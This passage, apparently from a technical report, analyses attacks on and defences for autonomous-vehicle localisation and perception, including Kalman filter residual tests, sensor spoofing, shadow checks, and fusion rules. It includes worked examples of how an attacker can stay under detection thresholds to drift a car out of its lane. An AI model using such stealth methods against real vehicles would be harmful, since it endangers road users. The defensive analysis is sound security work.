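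Fingerprints make this flooding harder, but an attacker can copy them by receiving each pulse pair and sending it back after a short delay. The delay makes the ghost appear further away than the attacker's device, so a device 20 m ahead could place a ghost at 25 m by waiting 33 billionths of a second. Neither kind of hardening helps against a real object whose shape misleads the detector, because its echoes are genuine.

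### Authentic messages with false contents

A valid authentication code shows that a message came from someone with the key and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that its contents are true.

Suppose an attacker transmits false satellite signals and the car's receiver calculates a position 2 m too far to the left. The receiver is running its original software, so secure boot and hashing detect nothing wrong. It sends the false position on time, in a message with the correct counter and code. The position also passes any reasonable range check. Authenticating the satellite signal helps only partly. Galileo, the European satellite system, signs its navigation data so that an attacker can't forge it. But an attacker can rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay, which leaves the signature intact but changes the arrival times the receiver uses to calculate its position. To detect the error,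 the car needs other evidence, such as a prediction based on its own movement.

Suppose an attacker controls the main computer, which holds a valid key. Engineers can prevent the attacker from copying the key by storing it in a hardware security module, a protected chip that performs the calculations without revealing the key. However, the attacker can still use the chip to authenticate a false command. The file hashes also remain correct if the attack changed only working memory. The attacker can switch off a command limit on the main computer, but the same limit in the steering unit still works, which is a good reason to put it there.

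The attacker can stay within that limit. At 20 m/s, a steering angle of 1 degree produces about 2.5 m/s² of sideways acceleration, below the limit of 3 m/s², and the rate limit lets the wheels reach this angle in 0.1 s. On a straight road, the car then moves 1.75 m sideways, half the width of a typical 3.5 m lane, in about 1.2 s. A limit low enough to block this command would also block it on bends where it is correct. The braking limit has the same weakness, because the ghost vehicle described earlier makes the car brake at 4.5 m/s², which any limit has to allow in a real emergency.

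A command limit can still reduce the harm, because it keeps an attacker from throwing the car sideways almost immediately. It gives the software roughly ten more updates before the car crosses into the next lane, and a filter or second controller that knows where the lane is can use that time to respond.

### What the rules require

To get a vehicle type approved in countries that use UN Regulation 155, manufacturers must assess the risks, protect the vehicle with proportionate measures, and test those measures before approval. The vehicle must be able to detect and prevent attacks and provide data for investigating them. The regulation covers attacks but not random faults, so it isn't the source of requirements for watchdogs or checksums.

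An annex to the UNECE regulation links threats to measures. If a measure is relevant to an identified risk, the manufacturer must use it or, if it isn't sufficient, add another. The vehicle must verify the authenticity and integrity of messages it receives, including those from other vehicles and diagnostic devices. Manufacturers must protect cryptographic keys. They must also authenticate software and protect its integrity to guard against corrupted applications. The requirement for malicious messages on the internal CAN network is weaker, as manufacturers only "should" consider measures to detect them. The regulation doesn't prescribe secure boot, a particular length of authentication code or a hashing interval.

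Its treatment of false measurements is also weak. The annex includes sensor manipulation, for example by holding a magnet near the gearbox sensor. The measure it lists for physical manipulation is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which wouldn't stop a laser or radio signal from outside the car. Elsewhere it suggests that comparing data from different sources could reduce the effect of manipulated sensor data, but it doesn't require this.

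ISO/SAE 21434, an international standard for vehicle cyber security, describes how a company should identify, treat and monitor risks throughout a vehicle's life, but doesn't prescribe particular technologies. Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency says in *Cyber Security and Software Updating* that the requirements of Regulation 155 map closely to this standard. The regulation mentions the standard only in a footnote, as an example of the risk-assessment knowledge that approval staff need, so it doesn't require compliance with it.

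Regulators are also considering senders with valid credentials. A British proposal from April 2026, listed in the vehicle regulation database GlobalAutoRegs, would extend the annex to risks from companies that operate automated vehicles. An attacker who broke into an operator's computers could send its vehicles requests that appeared to come from the operator. The proposal would have manufacturers tell operators about the risks and the minimum security they expect for workstations connected to the vehicle.

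## What does filtering the vehicle's estimated position and speed catch?

The car can detect a false satellite position, even one that passes every low-level integrity check, by comparing it with a prediction based on the car's own movement. If the car was in the middle of its lane 0.1 s ago and drove straight on, it can't now be 2 m to the left. Localisation software already makes this comparison in its Kalman filter, so a test for false data needs little more than a threshold. An attacker who keeps the difference between the reported and predicted positions below that threshold can still move the estimate slowly.

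### Predict, then correct

A Kalman filter stores an estimate of the vehicle's state and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) describes localisation filters whose state consists of the vehicle's position, velocity and attitude (the direction it points and how far it tilts). The filter first predicts the new state from the old one and the motion the inertial sensor has measured since. This increases the uncertainty, because small errors in the measured motion add up. When the satellite receiver or the lidar scan matcher delivers a position, the filter moves its prediction part of the way towards that position.

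Suppose the filter estimates that the example car is 100 m along a straight road and travelling at 20 m/s. After 0.1 s it predicts a position of 102 m, but the satellite receiver reports 102.5 m. The difference of 0.5 m is the residual. The filter corrects its prediction by a fraction of the residual, called the gain:

K = P/(P + R)

P is the variance of the prediction error and R is the variance of the measurement error. A variance is the square of the standard deviation, which is roughly the size of a typical error. If the standard deviations are 0.1 m for the prediction and 0.3 m for the measurement, the gain is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.1, and the new estimate is 102.05 m. If the prediction were less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, the gain would be 0.74 and the estimate would be 102.37 m. A full filter does the same with vectors and matrices, so a position residual also corrects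 the speed. The examples here leave out that correction.

The prediction can also come from the commands sent to the vehicle. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (Lesi, Juliato and colleagues, 2021) predicts a car's position in its lane from the steering angle and a model of how the car responds. The source of the prediction affects which faults the filter can reveal. If the brakes fail, the inertial sensor measures that the car is not slowing as it should, so a prediction based on that sensor stays correct and the residual stays small, whereas a prediction based on the braking command would be wrong and the residual would grow.

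### One residual or a running total

Residuals vary even when nothing is wrong. In the example filter, their standard deviation is √(P + R), or 0.32 m. The single-sample test, also called the chi-squared test, raises an alarm if r²/(P + R) exceeds a threshold, where r is the residual. Shen and colleagues give 3.841 as the usual threshold. In the example filter, 5% of correct measurements exceed it, with residuals above 0.62 m. With ten updates a second, that is one false alarm every two seconds. This rate is acceptable if the filter only skips the suspicious measurement, but not if every alarm stops the car.

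In Lesi and colleagues' method, an engineer instead chooses a false-alarm probability, such as one in a million per sample, and calculates the threshold from it. With that probability, the example filter would raise an alarm at 1.55 m, and correct measurements would cause a false alarm about once every 28 hours of driving.

A single-sample test catches sudden jumps. *Attack-Aware Multi-Sensor Integration Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation Systems* (Lee, Cho and Min, 2017) simulates an attack that shifts the satellite position by 10 m, more than six times this threshold. A bit flip in the scan matcher that moves one position by several metres is just as easy to detect. Localisation needs protection against hardware faults because of its long running time, and this test provides some of it.

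A smaller error that lasts needs a test with memory. The cumulative test, often called CUSUM, adds up the residuals. Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Bouffanais (2019), in *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this form:

S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − δ)

The total S starts at zero. For each sample, the test adds the size of the residual and subtracts a fixed allowance, δ. An alarm sounds when S exceeds a threshold, and S then resets to zero. S can't fall below zero, so a long run of small residuals can't offset the residuals from a later attack.

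Suppose there is no noise, the filter updates ten times a second, δ is 0.3 m and the alarm threshold is 1 m. If an attacker holds the residual at 0.5 m, S grows by 0.2 m per sample. It reaches 1 m on the fifth sample and exceeds it on the sixth, which raises the alarm after 0.6 s. If the attacker holds the residual at 0.3 m, S stays at zero and the alarm never sounds. The filter still corrects its estimate by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 m at each update, so the estimate moves 0.3 m every second.

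The controller then steers to correct an error that doesn't exist, which moves the real car in the opposite direction. Shen and colleagues calculate that the error must exceed 0.9 m to take a car off the road and 2.4 m to put it in the oncoming lane. At 0.3 m a second, the error reaches 0.9 m in 3 s and 2.4 m in 8 s.

To keep the residual constant, the attacker has to keep moving the false position ahead of the estimate. If the false position stays 0.5 m from the true one, the estimate approaches it and the residual shrinks by a tenth each update, from 0.5 m to 0.45 m and then 0.405 m. S peaks at about 0.55 m, so the alarm never sounds, but the error can't grow beyond 0.5 m.

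The allowance also has to exceed the average size of a normal residual, which is 0.25 m in the example filter, or S will keep growing in ordinary driving. The formula in Lee and colleagues' paper has no allowance, so with the example filter's noise, S would pass 1 m after about four samples without any attack.

### The price of fewer false alarms

With normally distributed noise, the thresholds in the worked example would cause false alarms several times a minute. Raising them makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The next table compares three tests on the example filter under the same noise assumption, each tuned to cause one false alarm roughly every 28 hours. The thresholds of the cumulative tests are approximate. The last three columns show how long each test takes to raise an alarm when an attacker holds the residual constant.

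| Test | Alarm threshold | Largest residual that never raises an alarm | Residual of 2 m | Residual of 1 m | Residual of 0.4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sample | 1.55 m | 1.55 m | 0.1 s | never | never |
| Cumulative, δ = 0.5 m | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | never |
| Cumulative, δ = 0.3 m | 5 m | 0.3 m | 0.3 s | 0.8 s | 5.1 s |

With a gain of 0.1 and ten updates a second, a constant residual of 1 m moves the estimate by 1 m every second. The single-sample test therefore lets an attacker shift the estimate by up to 1.55 m a second indefinitely. The most sensitive cumulative test reduces this to 0.3 m a second, but it reacts more slowly to large errors. It catches the 0.4 m residual only after the estimate has moved 2 m, which is enough to take the car off the road.

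A car can run all three tests at once and act on the first alarm, but this can produce up to three times as many false alarms. More accurate sensors also help. If prediction and measurement errors were both half as large, the car could use thresholds half as large, which would halve the undetected drift.

Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, analyse this worst case in general. Their attacker knows the model, the detector and every measurement, and chooses false values that keep the detector just below its limit. After a long attack, the bound on the estimation error under the single-sample test is √(α/b) times the bound under the cumulative test, where α is the single-sample threshold and b the cumulative test's allowance, both in squared, scaled units.

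For two measured quantities and false-alarm rates between 1% and 10%, they conclude that the single-sample bound is at least twice as large as the cumulative test's, but their own formula gives 1.5 to 2.1 times. The cumulative test's advantage grows as the false-alarm rate falls. For one measured quantity and a rate of one in a million, the formula gives 4.9, close to the ratio of 1.55 to 0.3 in the table. To use the cumulative test's full limit, an attacker must also know the current value of S, which the car never transmits.

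Their bounds on the total error apply to systems in which errors fade by themselves, such as the chemical reactor in their simulation, so they don't cover a car's position. A car that is 1 m too far left stays there until something steers it back, so small undetected residuals can add up to an error of any size. The vehicle needs another source of position to correct the estimate.

Real disturbances make the trade-off worse. Lesi and colleagues point out that side wind or a sloping road changes the residual in the same way as a false measurement. A fixed threshold must either be high enough to allow for the strongest wind or raise false alarms. They therefore let the threshold depend on another sensor's reading. In a car, this sensor could measure the torque of the steering motor, which rises when the wheels meet resistance.

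They tested the method on an electric motor controlled by small Arduino computers. Loading the motor slowed it and increased the residual, but it also increased the current, which raised the threshold. The residual therefore stayed below the threshold under load, but exceeded it when an attack changed the speed reading by 10%. The method depends on the current sensor being correct, since an attacker could raise the threshold by inflating its reading.

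### Attacks that leave the residual unchanged

The same researchers simulated a lane-keeping car in which an attacker sent false steering commands ten times as often as the real controller. The car left its lane, but the residual didn't change, because the filter predicted the car's movement from all the commands on the network, including the false ones, and the car responded to them as predicted.

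To detect this attack, Lesi and colleagues added a second filter that models the controller. It calculates which command the controller should send for the current sensor readings and compares this with the commands on the network. The pattern of residuals also helps to locate the fault roughly, but in the motor experiment, a compromised sensor unit and a compromised actuator unit produced the same pattern. A rate check or message authentication would also stop this attack. The second filter is more useful when the controller is compromised and sends wrong commands with a valid authentication code.

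Earlier research on drones and small ground vehicles had already used models that include the controller. In 2018 Choi and colleagues introduced control invariants, which describe how a vehicle and its controller should behave together. They built a check of these invariants into the control program and applied it to eleven vehicles. In 2020 Quinonez and colleagues presented SAVIOR, which used nonlinear models and a cumulative test. Lesi and colleagues ran their check on a separate unit, so that an attacker who takes over the control program can't switch it off.

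An attacker who can change both the commands and the measurements can hide completely. *Ensuring Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (Griffioen, Krogh and Sinopoli, 2022) gives the method for a linear system. The attacker uses the model to calculate how far the false commands have moved the system and subtracts that movement from every measurement. If false steering has moved the car 1 m to the left, the attacker shifts each reported position 1 m to the right. The residuals then have the same statistics as in normal driving, so no threshold can distinguish the attack from normal driving. Chamanbaz and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that an attacker can't change commands and measurements at the same time.

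One countermeasure is a physical watermark, a small random variation that the controller adds to its commands and keeps secret. If the controller varies the steering slightly, the measured rotation of the car should contain the same variations. A recording from earlier in the drive contains different variations, so the watermark reveals replayed measurements. For attackers who control both actuators and sensors, Griffioen and colleagues describe a "moving target" defence, which keeps changing the system's physical behaviour so that the attacker's model is never accurate. In a passenger car, both defences need variations that are large enough to measure but too small for passengers to notice.

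### How many sensors can be wrong?

A car with several sensors may be able to work out which ones are giving false readings. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) show in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* that software can recover the true state despite an attacker corrupting q sensors only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2q sensors.

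Three sensors can tolerate one corrupted sensor but not two. Suppose each sensor measures how far the car is from the middle of its lane, and the readings are 0 m, 0 m and 1 m. If an attacker controls at most one sensor, the car must be in the middle, because a true value of 1 m would mean that two sensors were giving false readings. If the attacker controls two sensors, the readings could be 1 m, 1 m and 0 m when the car is in the middle, and the same reasoning would wrongly put it 1 m away.

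With two sensors, the car can't recover from even one false reading. If one shows 0 m and the other 1 m, the car can detect that something is wrong, but no calculation can identify which reading is false. More generally, *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) shows that recovery is impossible once an attacker controls half or more of the sensors.

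*Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) restates the condition as a requirement that the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2q sensors are removed. To tolerate one corrupted sensor out of six, an engineer would have to check this for all 15 pairs, which is easy at the design stage.

The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The system is linear and the software knows its model exactly. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) extends the underlying condition to nonlinear systems.
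- The measurements contain no noise. With noise, a small false value can pass as an ordinary error, which is how the slow drift works.
- The attacker can give the corrupted sensors any values, but always controls the same ones. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic if taking over a sensor takes much longer than estimating the state. It may not hold for an attacker with a transmitter who can switch quickly from one sensor to another.

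Under the theorem, a sensor counts only if its readings would differ between the two states, so most of the example car's sensors don't help against a sideways drift. If the car were 1 m further left on a straight road, its wheel-speed sensors and inertial sensor would give the same readings. Only the satellite position and the lidar's match to the map would change, unless the software also compares camera images with the map. Two sensors are enough to detect a disagreement, but not to determine which one is wrong. A second satellite receiver wouldn't help much, because one false signal could corrupt the readings of both.

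### When the filter rejects the wrong sensor

A Kalman filter resolves such disagreements according to the uncertainty in its estimate, which can favour the attacker. Shen and colleagues studied the localisation filter in Baidu Apollo, which combines satellite positions, lidar positions and inertial measurements. The filter uses the single-sample test to exclude outliers. Its developers had tested it on a large fleet and reported an average accuracy of about 5 cm.

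Shen and colleagues first calculated the strongest possible satellite attack at different points in a recorded drive. In 71% of cases the estimate moved by less than 0.5 m, so combining the sensors usually protected the car. In a few cases it moved more than 2 m, and the error grew exponentially. The satellite position had come to dominate the estimate, and the filter had started to reject correct measurements from the other sensors. They call this the take-over effect. It began in periods when sensor noise and inaccuracies in the algorithms had increased the uncertainty of the filter's estimate.

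This can happen in the example filter. Suppose the standard deviation of its prediction has risen to 0.5 m. With the usual threshold of 3.841, the filter now accepts any satellite position within 1.14 m of the prediction. The attacker sends one that is 1.1 m too far left. With a gain of 0.74, the estimate moves 0.81 m to the left, and the filter becomes more certain of it because it has just received a measurement. The lidar then reports the correct position with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The filter now accepts a lidar position only if it is within 0.54 m of the estimate, so it rejects the correct position as an outlier.

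In the full attack, called FusionRipper, the attacker follows the car with a transmitter, measures when the filter becomes vulnerable, and then increases the false offset exponentially. Shen and colleagues tested this on six recordings. Given two minutes, the attack succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to take the car off the road and at least 91.3% of attempts to put it in the oncoming lane. Successful attacks took less than 35 s on average.

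These rates are for the best attack settings on each recording, which a real attacker wouldn't know. With settings found in advance through up to half a day of trials, the rates were 84.2% and 80.7%. The researchers used recorded sensor data rather than a moving car, but allowing for the car's steering response changed the success rates by less than 4%.

The results are from one filter in 2020, but the weakness is still relevant. The survey by Zhang and colleagues notes that self-driving cars depend heavily on sensor fusion because they need to know their position to within a lane. In the survey's error graph, a false measurement passes through fusion if its error dominates the combined estimate, which is what happens in a take-over.

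A filter that discards outliers could make the take-over easier to notice by also adding them up in a cumulative test. In the example, the rejected lidar position is 0.81 m from the estimate. If that gap persisted, a cumulative test with δ = 0.3 m and a threshold of 5 m would raise an alarm after ten lidar positions, or 1 s. The alarm would show that the lidar and the estimate disagree, but the car would need a third source to determine which one is wrong.

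### Cheap to run, but blind to other road users

The filter needs little computation because it works with only a few numbers. Lesi and colleagues use a lane-keeping model with four: the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its angle to the lane, and the rate at which each changes. A prediction, a correction from two measurements and a single-sample test take about 60 multiplications and additions if the gain stays constant. At 100 updates a second, the filter performs 6,000 operations a second, while an ordinary processor core can perform more than a billion. Lesi and colleagues ran three filters on one of their Arduino computers.

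The cumulative test needs only a few more operations and one stored number. Both tests use a residual that the localisation filter calculates anyway, so they add almost no delay. Matching the lidar scan to the map takes the most computation, and the car has to do that even without a defence.

The filter's detection is also limited by its small state, which contains the car's own position, velocity and attitude but nothing about other road users. Suppose a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead and an attacker removes the pedestrian's points from the lidar scan. The scan matcher can still use the buildings, kerbs and signs, so it calculates the car's position correctly. That position agrees with the filter's prediction, so the residual stays small and no alarm sounds. The same happens if the detector misses the pedestrian without an attack. The pedestrian is already within the car's 33 m braking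 distance, so only swerving could avoid a collision. Detecting that someone has disappeared requires a separate prediction for each detected object.

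## What does filtering detected objects catch?

A tracker predicts where each detected object should be next, so the software can detect when one disappears. If a pedestrian 30 m ahead appeared in the last ten scans and nothing has moved in front of them, their absence from the next scan is suspicious. The tracker can keep the pedestrian on the object list for a few more scans while the software checks the camera image. But if an attacker hides the pedestrian from the first scan onwards, the tracker has no track to continue.

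Other tests check whether an object is consistent with data from another sensor, the way a lidar works, or the rest of the scene. Their results differ widely for the ghost vehicle considered earlier, which is 25 m ahead and appears to be moving at 5 m/s.

### Agreement between sensors

An agreement test checks whether the same object appears in two sensors' data. The software uses the positions of the lidar and camera on the car to calculate where a lidar object should appear in the image. A ghost 1.8 m wide at 25 m should fill about 4 degrees of the camera's view. If the camera records only empty road there, the test flags the ghost. Radar data can also be compared because radar measures the closing speed directly, which should be 15 m/s in this case.

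The test can also reveal objects the lidar missed. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026), existing countermeasures don't reliably stop the detector from missing pedestrians when an attacker floods the lidar with laser pulses. The lidar's object list then has no entry for those pedestrians, but the camera may still detect them.

The agreement test requires the sensors' views to overlap. Zhou, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving*, found substantial overlap between camera images and lidar data in recorded drives. They treat the overlap partly as duplicate data to trim, but giving each sensor its own part of the road to save computing would make the agreement test impossible.

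Data from different sensors must also come from the same moment. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar data in a recorded drive by 1 s, a network that combines camera and lidar data missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. A low-level check of the capture times would reveal such a delay with less computation than a comparison of objects.

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests working out which of two disagreeing sensors is wrong by checking which one's data stays consistent over time. If the camera has recorded an empty road for two seconds and the lidar suddenly detects a vehicle in the middle of it, the lidar is probably wrong. The test misses a false object if the attacker also puts a matching one into the camera image.

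### Shadows behind solid objects

A solid object blocks the lidar's pulses, so the scan should contain almost no points on the ground behind it. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, use this gap to test whether an object is real. If d is the distance to the object, h its height and H the height of the lidar, the shadow has the length

l = d × h/(H − h)

If the lidar is 1.8 m above the road, a car 1.5 m tall and 6 m away should leave a shadow 30 m long. The software searches this area for points up to 0.2 m above the ground. It gives more weight to points near the object or the shadow's centre line than to points at the edges, where real shadows often contain stray echoes. If the combined score exceeds a threshold, the software flags the object.

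Hau and colleagues examined 607 real objects by hand and found shadows behind 98.3% of them. They also added fake objects to 600 recorded scenes, 5 to 8 m ahead of the car. Their shadow test flagged 94% of the fake objects, but also 6.9% of the real ones. With five real objects nearby, that error rate would cause a false alarm about every three scans. A second classifier can correct some of these mistakes, but a missing shadow is still a weak reason to delete an object.

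Most of the missed ghosts appeared where the lidar had recorded no ground points anyway. Most of the wrongly flagged real objects had a larger object behind them, and its points fell inside the expected shadow.

The test's reliability depends on how many false points an attacker can produce. Each false point replaces the real one that the same pulse would have recorded, so the ghost also leaves a partial shadow. Hau and colleagues assume that an attacker can produce at most 200 false points. Between 5 and 10 m away, a 2 m by 2 m patch of road contains about 860 points, so most of the ground behind the ghost stays in the scan. Between 15 and 20 m, it contains about 200, so the attacker can produce a convincing shadow. The researchers therefore limit the test to 10 m, which means it can't check the ghost at 25 m.

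Attack devices have also improved. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026), a collection of simulated lidar attacks for testing detectors, cites devices that inject 4,200 and 16,000 points. A real car between 5 and 10 m away produces about 2,000 points on the lidar that Hau and colleagues used. An attacker would need more points to fool a lidar with higher resolution, but Hau and colleagues concede that no defence would work against an attacker who can match the lidar's point density.

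### Plausible motion

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposed using motion to expose false lidar objects. A motion test compares an object's new position with its earlier track and with how that type of object can move. If a vehicle ahead jumps 2 m to the side between scans 0.1 s apart, it would have to be moving sideways at 20 m/s, so the test flags it. This catches a bit flip in an object's position, or a false object that the attacker can't hold steady.

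A false vehicle that stays steady from scan to scan passes the filter. In ATLAS, each false vehicle lasts for 32 scans, or 3.2 s. Some stay at one place on the road, like a parked car, and others keep a fixed distance from the victim, as if the attacker were driving alongside. Those at a fixed distance copy every change in the victim's speed without delay, so if the victim brakes lightly and the vehicle ahead slows by the same amount in the same scan, the vehicle ahead is probably false.

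An attacker can also make the tracker discard an object's history. In another experiment with recorded data, Zhang and colleagues changed the label of a nearby car to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the old one. The new track was too short for the software to make a prediction, even though the car remained in the sensor data throughout. A tracker that ignored label changes would avoid this, but might confuse a car with a motorcycle passing close to it.

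Ordinary design choices can block an attack too. Baidu Apollo smooths tracks and may skip prediction for objects that barely move. The survey concludes that the attack described earlier, in which objects around a parked car led to hard braking, would therefore fail in Apollo.

### Fit with the scene

A scene test checks whether an object makes sense where it is. If an attacker projects a picture of a pedestrian onto a building, the detector may report a person, but the map and the lidar place that person in a wall 3 m above the pavement, so the test flags the detection. It also flags a car that is half the usual size for its distance.

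The ghost 25 m ahead passes the filter because it is on the road, in a lane, and moving at a normal speed. Attackers can choose such positions, and ATLAS aligns its false vehicles with the ground so that they fit the scene. Real objects can also fit the scene badly, such as a pedestrian on a motorway or a lorry lying on its side, and the car must still avoid them. A poor fit is therefore a good reason to check another sensor, but deleting the object on this evidence alone would be dangerous.

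### The price of waiting for more scans

Sensor noise and bit flips often create false objects that appear in only one scan. A persistence rule removes these objects by accepting an object only after the detector has found it in n consecutive scans. This delays the response to a real object by n − 1 scan periods. For the example car, requiring three scans delays the response by 0.2 s, or 4 m of travel at 20 m/s.

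The rule works well against random errors. If the detector reports a false object at a given place in 5% of scans, independently each time, one appears every 2 s on average. With a three-scan rule, one gets through about every 14 minutes.

The filter delays real objects for just as long. When the tractor appeared 25 m ahead, the unprotected Autoware chain had about 0.25 s to spare. A three-scan rule uses 0.2 s of that margin. With a four-scan rule, the car brakes too late and hits the tractor at a relative speed of about 3 m/s.

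The delay is longer if the detector sometimes misses the object, because each miss restarts the count. If the detector finds a distant pedestrian in 70% of scans, the average delay under the three-scan rule is 0.54 s instead of 0.2 s. Accepting an object after three detections within five consecutive scans reduces the average to 0.35 s, but the filter then accepts a random false object about every three minutes.

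Requiring detected objects to persist for longer is a poor defence against deliberate attacks. To reject the false vehicles in ATLAS, a rule would have to require an object to appear in 33 scans before accepting it. The example car would travel 64 m in that time, almost twice its braking distance.

### One sensor or all of them?

When sensors disagree about an object, a fusion rule determines whether it goes on the list. Suppose each sensor misses a real object in 5% of scans and reports a false one in 1%, and their errors are independent. The table compares three rules.

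| Rule | Real objects missed | False objects accepted | What an attacker can do with one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or lidar | 0.25% | 2% | Add a ghost |
| Camera and lidar | 9.75% | 0.01% | Hide a real object |
| Two of camera, lidar and radar | 0.7% | 0.03% | Neither |

Requiring more sensors to agree on an object removes more ghosts but also loses more real objects. The two-of-three rule looks best, but these numbers are based on the assumptions that radar detects objects as reliably as the camera and lidar, and that the three sensors make errors independently. Fog or glare can weaken the camera and lidar together.

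A car can combine a fusion rule with persistence. It could respond immediately to an object that two sensors confirm and wait three scans before responding to an object that only one detects. It would then brake for the tractor without extra delay. If the camera missed a pedestrian in the dark, the car would start braking 4 m later, which is much better than leaving the pedestrian off the list. A lidar ghost that lasts longer than three scans would still make the car brake.

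Many newer systems have no such explicit rule. In early fusion, the software attaches camera information to each lidar point, and a neural network detects objects in the combined data. The network has learned how much to rely on each sensor, so engineers have to test what happens when one of them is wrong.

### Attacks on fused perception

In their September 2025 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation against sensor fusion. The other 55 may succeed less often than reported against a car that fuses its sensors. But so few tests also provide little evidence that fusion would stop an attacker who had planned for it.

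Some earlier attacks did target the fusion of camera and lidar data. In 2021, Cao and colleagues designed a 3D-printed object that both the camera and the lidar detectors failed to recognise. In 2022, Hallyburton and colleagues changed only the lidar data, but placed the false points so that the lidar dominated the fused result. Their attack works because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. If the attacker puts a ghost object on the same line of sight as a real car, the real car's image seems to confirm it.

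Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, put matching false objects into camera and lidar data. They inserted a car or pedestrian 20 to 40 m ahead in each of 400 recorded scenes. The detector accepted 342 of these false objects (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians.

This was a digital simulation. A real attacker would have to aim an infrared projector and a lidar spoofer at a moving car and keep both false objects aligned to within tens of milliseconds. Khan and Hasan give no success rate for false lidar points alone, so the matching image's contribution is unknown. The result does show that the detector had no other test that would reject a well-placed false object.

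A manufacturer that upgrades its detector should test its filters against false objects again. Zhang, Panse and colleagues compared nine detectors, including one that fuses camera and lidar data. Those that did better on ordinary driving data tended to cope better when an attacker removed points, but were more likely to accept false vehicles. The researchers attribute this weakness to a common training method, in which developers paste recorded objects into other scenes to create more examples. ATLAS creates its false vehicles in a similar way, which may exaggerate the weakness, although some attack devices also replay recorded scans.

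### Sensor faults in Baidu Apollo

Fusion also has to handle accidental faults. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) present FADE, a method for injecting such faults into complete driving software. They simulated 16 types of camera fault and 8 types of lidar fault in Apollo, which processes camera and lidar data separately before fusing the results.

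For each fault, the researchers generated 100 traffic scenarios and drove each one with and without the fault. A search program varied the fault's settings, such as the angle of a loose sensor, to find the most dangerous ones. They counted a violation if the car collided, blocked others, broke a speed limit, ran a red light or failed to reach its destination, but only if the fault-free car had done none of these. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

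Camera faults caused between 0.2 violations on average, for mist on the lens, and 34.2, for a broken lens. Lidar faults caused between 51 and 95. The same kind of damage had very different effects on the two sensors:

| Fault | Average violations in simulation | Share of selected cases reproduced on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Camera rotated | 0.6 | Not tested |
| Camera lens partly covered | 25.8 | 60% |
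| Spots on the camera lens | 24.9 | 62% |
| Lidar displaced | 90.6 | 80% |
| Lidar rotated | 95 | 82% |

For the last column, Tian and colleagues recreated dangerous cases on an Apollo vehicle, covering the lens with paper and using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. Strong light aimed at both sensors had the highest rate, 92%, because neither sensor could make up for the other.

These numbers don't predict how often a car would fail on the road, because the search looked for the worst settings and the real-vehicle tests used only cases that had already failed in simulation. The contrast between the sensors is more informative. Apollo's fusion corrects many camera errors with lidar data, but is much worse at correcting lidar errors with camera data. In the camera–radar system studied in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, attacks on the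 camera did much more damage than the radar attacks tested. Engineers therefore need to find out which sensor dominates their own system and protect it first.

A filter could catch a rotated lidar by comparing many objects at once. A rotation of 1 degree moves an object at 30 m sideways by about 0.5 m and one at 60 m by about 1 m, always in the same direction. If all lidar objects are offset from their camera images in this pattern, the cause is probably a loose sensor rather than a ghost object, which would produce only one mismatch.

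### How long the tests take

Comparing a few dozen positions takes little time, but searching the raw lidar points takes longer. On a six-core desktop processor, Hau and colleagues' shadow test averaged 3 to 6 ms per real object and 17 to 20 ms per ghost. Checking ten nearby pedestrians one after another, at 6.4 ms each, would take 64 ms of a 100 ms cycle. The researchers give 46.6 ms as the worst case for a ghost car, but this is the average plus one standard deviation, so some checks will take longer.

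Those timings are from 2020, and a faster processor or programming language should reduce them. But *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, published in October 2026, still lists the delay and computing load of consistency checks as questions for future research.

Attackers can also slow down the perception software. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes a camera attack, SlowTrack, that made the tracking stage 453.8 times slower and the whole perception chain 28.4 times slower on average. If tracking normally takes 1 ms, the example car would travel 9 m before the slowed tracking finished. The software should therefore limit how many objects it tracks and checks in each cycle, and process those the car would reach first before the others.

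### Driving networks without an object list

A filter on the object list has no effect on an end-to-end network, which turns sensor data directly into a trajectory. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) points out that many consistency checks need object boxes or class scores, which end-to-end systems don't provide.

Sahu and colleagues attacked two such networks in a driving simulator. They blurred the camera images, added coloured stripes or inserted ghost objects, and left all other sensors untouched. They measured driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each violation. For example, a car that completes half the route and hits one pedestrian scores 25 instead of 50. The attacks reduced the score by up to 99%, and they could cause serious failures without changing every image. Correct data from the other sensors did not prevent this, because nothing forced the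 networks to rely on it.

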